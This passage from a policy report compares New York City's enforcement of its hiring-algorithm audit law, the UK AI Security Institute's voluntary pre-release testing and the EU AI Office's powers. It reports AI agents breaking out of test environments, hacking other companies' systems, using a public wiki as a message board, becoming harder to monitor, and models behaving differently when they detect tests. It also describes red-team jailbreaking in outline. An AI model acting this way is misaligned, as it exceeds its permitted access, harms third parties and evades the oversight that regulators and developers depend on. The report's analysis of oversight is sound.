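An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor first works out a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants who advance. Dividing each rate by the highest group's rate gives the impact ratio. With 1,000 applicants, the retailer's results might look like this:

| Group | Applicants | Selected for interview | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
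|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 150 | 72 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Hispanic | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black | 250 | 85 | 34% | 0.68 |

American employers have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The software would have had to select 100 Black applicants instead of 85 to reach 0.8. The auditor also calculates ratios for men and women and for combinations of sex and race, because a tool can have acceptable ratios for women and for Black applicants but still reject unusually many Black women. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

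The ratio measures only one kind of fault. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00 for every large group but be useless for hiring. The required calculations also leave out age and disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An auditor could therefore approve the software's selections without looking at what recruiters do with them.

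The retailer must publish a summary of the results on its website. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law imposes no duty to act when an audit reveals a disparity, so the retailer could publish the 0.68 and keep using the software. A rejected applicant might then use the figure in a discrimination claim, but the claim would fall under other laws and go to a court or a body such as the city's Commission on Human Rights.

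### Notices and fines

Employers must tell candidates at least ten business days in advance that they will use such a tool, and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice can be a paragraph on the employer's jobs page. It must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the department's rules don't oblige the employer to offer one.

Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. If the retailer used its software for 30 days without an audit, the maximum fine would be $500 plus 29 times $1,500, or $44,000. Each failure to notify a candidate would be a further violation, so a large employer could owe far more.

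As written, the law does well on the test for responsibility. It makes the employer answer for the tool, even if the employer bought the software from a vendor, and it states the penalties. But an employer that wrongly decides its tool is exempt will face those penalties only if somebody challenges the decision.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of compliance in which 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, much as job applicants would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Separately, Groves and colleagues found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

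Wright and colleagues explained why they can't prove from these figures that almost every employer ignored the law. Of the 373 employers without an audit report, some may not have used hiring software at all. Others may have used it but given its output too little weight for the law to apply. Any others were breaking the law. In all three cases, the employer's website shows no audit report, so the number of violators could be anywhere from zero to 373. The researchers called this result "null compliance".

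The published audits may not be typical either. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, and the researchers suggested that employers' discretion might explain this. If an auditor finds a ratio of 0.68, publishing it could invite a lawsuit that costs the employer much more than the fine. The employer therefore has a strong reason to conclude that its tool is exempt, or to change how recruiters use the tool so that the law no longer applies. The public would then see mostly good results even if many tools were biased.

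### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a report on how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed officials from the department, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation and the Commission on Human Rights. They also read the department's procedures, made test complaints by telephone, and repeated the department's check of 32 companies.

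The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The violations were only potential because nobody had formally investigated them, and one company could account for several. Even so, a few borderline cases can't explain a gap this large.

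Both reviews probably missed the worst offenders, the employers that were using such tools and had published nothing. The department had taken the 32 names from publications by Cornell University, where some of the *Null Compliance* researchers worked, and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had already published an audit, so neither review shows how many employers had not.

Complaints were unlikely to fill that gap. The department received only two in the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026). The auditors called 311, the city's telephone line for public services, to complain about hiring tools. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that only three of their 12 calls reached the right place, which matches DLA Piper's figure of 75 percent misrouted. Timko and Schmidt report that the city told one caller to complain to the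 employer that was allegedly breaking the law. The instructions on the department's website were also unclear, and its records often omitted the subject or outcome of a complaint.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that rarely looks for violations and whose hotline loses most calls would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints, closer review of bias audits and more use of the technology office's experts. But it declined to research why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to commit to investigating all the potential violations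 the auditors had found.

Like most audit offices, the Comptroller's office depends on others to apply pressure. In this case, that is mainly the City Council, which can question the commissioner and amend the law.

### Whether a dedicated AI body would have done better

The department blamed its difficulties partly on a lack of expertise. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that the department "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law. A dedicated AI body would have had people who could judge an auditor's data and methods, or test whether the retailer's software used zip codes as a stand-in for race.

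But a lack of expertise explains only part of the failure. The department could already ask the technology office for help and had a workbook for investigations, but DLA Piper reports that it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. Spotting some of the missed problems, such as a badly posted summary, required no knowledge of machine learning. The people who found them worked for a general government audit office and appear to have succeeded mainly by checking each requirement of the law more carefully.

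Relying on complaints would have caused trouble for any agency, because the applicants with the best grounds for complaint are among the least likely to complain. A woman rejected by the retailer's software gets the same email as every other rejected applicant. She doesn't know that the software marked down her zip code or how applicants from other areas fared. If the retailer never posted a notice, she may not even know that it used software.

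The law already allowed the department to investigate employers without waiting for complaints, as a dedicated AI body could have done. The department could have written to a random sample of employers that had posted nothing and asked what software they used. Even 50 honest replies would have given the city a better idea of compliance than two complaints in two years. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, which might have helped with employers that refused to answer.

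The narrow wording would also have limited a new body that inherited the same rules. Specialists might have written broader rules, since they would probably have known that people often follow a computer's recommendation even when they are supposed to weigh other evidence. But the technology office advised the department on its rules, so the process that produced the definition already included technical advice.

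Legislators can change the wording without creating an agency. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two state laws that don't rely on New York City's test. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Illinois employers must also give notice that they use AI, although the state has postponed the detailed rules. From October 2027, a Connecticut law will require notices whenever a tool's output is a substantial factor in an employment decision, but it doesn't require bias audits.

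New York could also require every large employer to state whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims an exemption, why. A false statement would be easier to prove than a missing audit is today. Bank examiners already get similar information from each bank's model inventory. Without such a requirement, a dedicated AI body would have to spend much of its time finding out whom to regulate.

One clear advantage of such a body is that it would not have to divide its attention between Local Law 144 and paid leave or delivery workers' wages. A consumer agency can reasonably decide that a case worth millions of dollars to underpaid workers matters more than a missing web page. An AI agency would have fewer other duties, though it too might prefer a prominent chatbot case to routine checks of hiring audits.

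### Changes in 2026

Samuel Levine became the department's commissioner in January 2026 and quickly took a tougher approach. He had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer agency. In May he told the council, in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), that the department had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, more than ever before. It was due to receive 181 new posts by the 2029 fiscal year. This weakens the argument that the department lacks the resources to look for violations itself.

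More money may not lead to more attention to hiring tools. Levine's testimony listed actions over delivery pay, work schedules, employment agencies' fees and much else, but did not mention Local Law 144. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) described similar priorities in April. A new data division could help find employers that have wrongly exempted themselves. But so far it has helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, and its leader plans to use it for wage and hour cases, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

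There are some signs of wider interest. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November WilmerHale named algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's main areas of scrutiny and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. The firm sells such advice, so its warning is weaker evidence than an actual case would be. By early December the department did not appear to have reported publicly on how far it had carried out the changes it promised the Comptroller.

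In August the Comptroller found that the technology office, which is supposed to supply the expertise, had only partly carried out three recommendations from 2023 on the city's own use of AI, according to Smart Cities Dive. The office had not finished setting up ways to monitor AI tools for accuracy and bias, which is close to the skill the department needs from it.

The City Council has done more about the city's own AI than about private employers' AI. In November 2025 it approved an office to oversee AI in city agencies (New York City Council, *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office Other AI Initiatives*, 2025). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of hiring tools and other algorithms, but only as they affect city employees. New York State's law on frontier models applies to the companies that develop them, so it doesn't cover the retailer either.

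A bill introduced in May 2026, and still in committee in June, would create an office of AI oversight inside the department. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), the office would run an online portal for complaints about AI, recommend enforcement actions and propose rules. The bill would put specialists and enforcement powers in one agency, but it refers to consumer protection laws, and it isn't clear that a complaint about a hiring tool would qualify. The portal would also depend on people knowing that an algorithm had harmed them.

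## The UK AI Security Institute: expert testing without legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute employs about a hundred AI specialists but can't fine anyone. New York City had the opposite problem with its law on hiring software, because the agency in charge of it could fine employers but knew little about AI.

Suppose a developer is about to release a general-purpose model that can answer detailed questions about biology. The model refuses to help anyone make a biological weapon, but unusual wording can get around the refusal, and the developer doesn't know this.

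### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He later recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Star. He announced the AI Safety Institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a government taskforce that had started work in April, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026).

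The Labour government elected in 2024 kept the institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 and said it better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025). The OECD describes the change as a broader mandate, but the government told Parliament that the team had always had these priorities and did not centre its work on bias or free speech (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). The AI Now Institute saw a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, 2025).

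Most British oversight of AI happens outside the AI Security Institute. A March 2023 white paper set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. *Governance of AI*, a Commons committee report, lists them as safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions and obtain redress. Financial regulators therefore deal with AI in banks, and biased hiring software of the kind at issue in New York would not normally concern the institute. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* notes that many of these regulators lack the money, powers or technical expertise for the job.

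### Access by agreement

The developer of the biology model can decide whether the institute sees it before release. At Bletchley, leading companies agreed to allow such testing, but some did not immediately follow through. Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 a Commons committee raised concerns about reports that the institute had been unable to test some models before release. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused to allow testing.

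Access has improved since then. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to share frontier models before release, according to the think tank CEPA. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement.

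A foreign government can also interrupt access. British officials had reason to fear this after a US export restriction in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily (University of Surrey). In July, researchers told MPs that the UK could not count on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). The AI minister, Narayan, said in October that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and US officials to retain early access (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). By then the institute was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

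### What testers do before release

If the developer submits the biology model, the institute can examine its abilities and its safeguards. To test the safeguards, a "red team" of staff poses as attackers and asks for forbidden help. When the model refuses, they reword the request and use software to try thousands of variations. If one succeeds, someone has to judge whether the answer would help a real attacker or merely sounds convincing. Government testers have an advantage here because they can draw on national security information that companies don't have.

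Tests of ability measure what a model could do if it tried. In one, models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The models could finish it much faster. Other researchers at the institute study whether chatbots can change people's political opinions, and whether models detect tests and behave differently during them. If the biology model behaved more cautiously whenever a request looked like a test, a good result would be weak evidence of what it would do for customers.

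The testers don't receive information about how companies train their leading models. Like a bank that buys a scoring model from a vendor, they have to rely mainly on how the product behaves.

When the red team finds a weakness, it tells the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. The biology model's developer would probably want to fix it, since a weapon made with the model's help would be a disaster for the company. But no law sets a deadline for the fix, and training the model to refuse one wording of a request may leave other wordings that still work. The institute also works with national security agencies so they can prepare for threats that developers may not be able to prevent.

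### The testing record and its sources

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute had evaluated 16 models by March 2025. CEPA put the total at more than 30 in 2026. The institute publishes some evaluations but shares some of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so outsiders can't check the total. CEPA praises the institute for openness, while The Star criticises it for secrecy. Both have a point, because the institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, but keeps many results private.

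The Star reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. This matches the institute's own account in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, so the claim comes largely from the organisation that did the testing. The claim has some independent support. A New York Times reporter watched the red team get past one chatbot's safeguards, although the newspaper agreed not to name the product. Academics in Italy also obtained bomb-related instructions from a model without the institute's help.

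The time testers need to get past a model's safeguards is a better measure of how careful its developer was than whether they succeed, because every model fails that test. The institute says its testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request, but needed several hours for later models. The safeguards probably did improve, since the testers were presumably getting better too, though the institute found that protection still varied widely.

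The best evidence that the institute's work leads to corrections comes from its testing of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025. CEPA reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. CEPA doesn't say whether the number came from the institute or OpenAI. Outsiders can test the released model but not the earlier version that had the weaknesses, so only those two organisations can confirm the account. It is also not public how many of the weaknesses OpenAI would have found by itself.

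The institute's results also inform ministers. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that frontier models could handle increasingly long cybersecurity tasks. Since late 2024, the length of task they could be relied on to finish had been doubling every five months. The newest models were ahead of that trend. The government cited this finding when explaining its plans for cyber defence, so the institute can be useful even when a company has nothing to fix.

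Testing before release can miss harms that appear once millions of people use a product. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute's analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. It isn't clear that the institute had tested the version responsible. The remit Kyle described covers such images only if they involve serious crimes, so other regulators had to deal with many of them.

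In July 2026, the institute reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions in its own tests. Narayan told Parliament that it had stopped the relevant work, investigated, published the results and begun to strengthen its security. He also said that established security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and similar ones at AI companies. The institute was open about its mistake, but its many AI experts had not prevented a lapse in ordinary security. It also conducted the investigation itself.

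### How the institute hired its experts

The institute built a group of AI specialists in about two years, partly by avoiding normal civil service limits. The FDA had spent years building a smaller group, then lost many of them within months. The institute can pay more than most government employers and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, according to the news site Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy let it work like a start-up.

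The pay is still low by industry standards. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, while technical workers at top AI companies can easily make more than a million dollars. Some recruits turned down far larger offers and described their time at the institute as a "tour of duty". Its top hires include Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI and became the institute's chief technology officer.

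Its budget has helped. The institute began with £100 million, more than twice the €46.5 million that Transformer reports for the EU AI Office. The Star reports government backing of £360 million, or about $480 million, compared with roughly $10 million in 2026 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The last two figures aren't directly comparable because the British one covers an unstated period, but even spread over ten years, it would give the institute almost five times as much per year as the US center.

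The institute reported around 250 employees in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical staff. The Star gave a total of roughly 100 in May 2026, but this figure seems to count only technical staff. More than half of the employees are unlikely to have left, and in October 2026 Narayan referred to "more than 100 technical specialists". The other staff presumably work on policy, operations and administration.

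There is no good public measure of turnover. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, left and is founding an AI company in San Francisco. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from the institute to the EU AI Office, and at least two people moved in the opposite direction in 2025. The leadership has also changed quickly. In May 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ. By September the director was Henry de Zoete. At the end of November, he and Nate Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) as the institute's directors.

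These moves don't show whether the institute loses people faster than other employers. But staff who see their jobs as a tour of duty may leave after a few years, so the institute needs to keep hiring well and record what each group learns. It has survived two changes of prime minister since Sunak, which suggests broad political support. It has no statutory mandate, though, so a future government could close it without repealing a law.

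Recruiting from AI companies also creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which an official body comes to serve the industry it oversees. Someone testing the biology model may have worked for its developer or hope to work there later. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining. But former colleagues can make cooperation easier, and CEPA says that hiring people from leading laboratories helped the institute win companies' trust. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the institute if they could see more of its results.

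### When a developer says no

If the developer refuses to submit the biology model, or submits it and then decides not to fix the weakness, the institute cannot demand access, delay the release or impose a penalty. Thurnherr and colleagues noted that the institute, unlike the EU AI Office, does not supervise how companies apply rules or investigate possible breaches. It could tell ministers about the danger or publish a warning, but publishing too much detail would help attackers, and a company that felt ill-treated might not submit its next model.

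*Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, found that ministers, too, lack the necessary powers. It listed ten gaps in British oversight, including the lack of any power to require access to models or to restrict or halt their deployment. Developers also have no general duty to report AI incidents. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

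Ministers and MPs could still put pressure on companies by acting on the institute's findings, much as parliaments back up audit offices. In late November the institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day, Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs and promised to publish it, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). But the warning concerned AI development in general, and no company had to explain a particular decision as a result.

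Parliament has had some difficulty questioning the institute. In September, Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that later published *Guardrails for growth*, complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He wrote that the committee needed the meeting to finish a separate inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce.

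### Whether a regulator would drive companies away

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued for a dedicated regulator in a report of 13 July 2026. According to MLex, the regulator would be able to compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when somebody identifies a harm. It could therefore order the developer to hand over the biology model and forbid its release until the weakness was fixed.

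Ritchie also argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that it would be more efficient to go to the developer. Thousands of British businesses might build the biology model into their own products, and most could not deal with the weakness if sector regulators asked them to. A single regulator could ask the developer to fix it once. Ritchie would still leave many uses of AI to the sector regulators.

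The main argument against making the institute a regulator is that companies talk to it because it can't punish them. If reporting a weakness could lead to a fine or a delayed release, a developer might answer only the questions it had to, or keep its doubts about the model to itself. Even with the legal power to make a company hand over a model, a regulator would struggle to get the engineers to volunteer their concerns.

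Ritchie takes this objection seriously and proposes keeping the regulator and the institute separate, with strict limits on what they can share. The institute already keeps companies' confidential information from the competition and communications regulators. But the regulator would then need another way to learn about the biology model's weakness. It could run its own tests, but it would have to compete with the institute for the same small group of experts.

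He also doubts that voluntary cooperation will last. Companies currently get free testing from skilled people. But as models become more dangerous, someone suing a company for negligence could use a report from the institute as evidence that the company knew about a risk, so the company might prefer not to receive the report.

The evidence so far is inconclusive. Some companies reportedly withheld models in 2024, when Britain had no frontier AI regulator, so voluntary status was not enough to secure access. Several later agreed to share them without any change in the law, which shows that cooperation can improve without compulsion. Companies would still benefit from the institute's skill and knowledge of security threats if a separate regulator existed, but nobody has tested how candid they would remain.

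Another concern is that companies might release their models late in Britain or not at all. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. Smith argues that the UK depends on foreign models, including for finding and repairing weaknesses in its own computer systems. Delays therefore do real harm. However, Britain had no law on frontier models during this period, so other rules or commercial decisions must explain the UK figure. The AI Act might explain the higher EU figure, but so might those other factors.

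### Promised legislation and the cyber bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Once in office, the government said it would soon consult on such rules and give the institute a legal basis, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But when an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That December, another MP regretted that there would be no AI bill in that session of Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025).

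Pressure grew after the incidents of summer 2026. In September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, 2026). On 12 October, the government promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said it would look at how organisations could report near misses as well as serious incidents (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

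A week later it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as learning how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. Smith reads the powers much more broadly, saying the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier.

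The government still planned to consult the industry and write more detailed regulations, so the amendment alone would not settle what developers have to do. The biology model might fall outside the new powers, because helping someone make a weapon is not a cyber risk to an essential service. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still found that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It recommended a combination of measures, including targeted laws and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

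Burnham has put much of his effort into an international agreement. Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham has committed to pushing for major safeguards before the G20 summit he will host in Manchester in November 2027, about a year after the institute's letter.

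## The EU AI Office: a dedicated body with power to investigate and fine

The EU AI Office has the powers that the UK institute lacks, but it has had them only since 2 August 2026. By early December, the only one it was publicly known to have used was the power to request information.

Suppose an American developer sells a general-purpose model in Europe. A bank builds the model into software that assesses loan applicants, and a manufacturer builds it into software that looks for tumours on chest scans. While the developer is testing a more capable successor, an agent running on the new model leaves its test environment and gets into another company's computers.

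### Models for the Office, products for national authorities

The Office supervises general-purpose models. Every developer of one must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The AI Act calls the most advanced models "models with systemic risk" and presumes that a model is one if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models must also report serious incidents. They must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

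Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

National authorities supervise most products that companies build with these models. They would supervise both the lending software and the tumour software, although the same model runs inside both. If a national authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. Christoph reported that legislators were also discussing in May 2026 whether to put the Office in sole charge of systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model.

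### From a request to a fine

The Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues. If talks aren't enough, Article 91 of the Act lets the Office request documents and information. After the agent's escape, it could ask for the developer's risk assessment, the security arrangements for the test and a list of earlier escapes.

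Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, either when the information it has is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to source code, the hosting infrastructure and a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing, if the integrity of the evaluation requires it. The Office could therefore examine a model's internals, while the UK's testers have to judge a model mainly by its behaviour.

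Under Article 93, the Office can require a developer to meet its obligations or reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Office may first talk to the developer again. If the developer offers to fix the problem, for example by cutting its test systems off from the internet, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. Companies often settle competition cases with the Commission this way.

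Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could owe up to €15 million, or 30 percent of its turnover. The same maximum applies to ignoring a request or refusing access, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1 percent or €7.5 million for these failures. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Article 101 also covers incomplete or misleading answers.

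The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Information requests and evaluations don't require formal proceedings, so opening them signals that the Commission is considering a fine. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before that point, such as keeping a model off the market.

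On paper, this satisfies the test for responsibility. The developer has to answer to the Commission, and the Act states what can happen if the developer fails to meet its duties.

### The agent incidents of summer 2026

The first serious cases came days before the AI Office gained its powers to investigate and fine. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 31 July Anthropic said its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Meta also had an incident that summer. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

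The public learned of the July cases from the companies, not the Office. OpenAI also notified the EU of the Hugging Face incident under the Act, according to an article linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

That kind of reporting has not always worked. On 11 September researchers published an account of a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, which distributes software to programmers. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the report the Act required. The duty to report already applied in May, although the Office couldn't yet enforce it.

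OpenAI did file a report on another episode, in which its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. Cornelißen explains that the date matters because developers must report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

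The Office therefore has a similar weakness to the FDA, which learns of most device failures from manufacturers. In the example, the Office might never hear about the agent's escape unless the developer reported it or the company whose computers the agent entered noticed and complained. The Office has since opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints, which could help it learn of incidents that a developer's staff know about but its managers would rather not report.

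### The year without powers

Developers of general-purpose models had to follow the Act from August 2025, but the Office could not enforce it until August 2026. In the meantime, the Office collected information from developers and discussed their risk assessments with them.

The Commission also planned to rely on warnings from an independent panel of scientists during that year, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But it didn't appoint the panel's members until June 2026, so the panel couldn't issue warnings for most of the year.

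### The August requests

On 24 August 2026, the Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Many of the questions concerned copyright and training data. Developers of the most advanced models got extra questions about systemic risk.

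Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the Office's safety questions, which covered how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said the Office had also asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

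The Commission didn't name the recipients. According to Cornelißen, the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal talks with the Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were both in such talks, so the developers whose agents had caused the most alarm may not have been among the first to receive a formal request.

### Further steps up to December

On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and mentioned that the Commission could recall the models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

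OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile given the Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October, the day the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control. Panel members contributed questions. The Office asked the companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, state whether any had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

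On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had announced no formal proceedings, finding of breach, corrective order or fine. A request for information doesn't mean the Office thinks a company broke the law.

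Four months is short by the Commission's standards. It opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of getting the power to do so in 2023. It fined X €120 million two years later. A similar delay might matter more for AI, because a developer could replace its model several times in two years.

### Whether the Act covers a test

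The developers' strongest defence may be that the incidents happened during testing, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test, and several lawyers doubt that it does. If they are right, the Office could act on the model that the bank and the device manufacturer already use, but not on the escape of an agent running on its unreleased successor.

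The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. This reading fits the purpose of the duty, since a dangerous model can do damage before anyone sells it. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product goes on the market.

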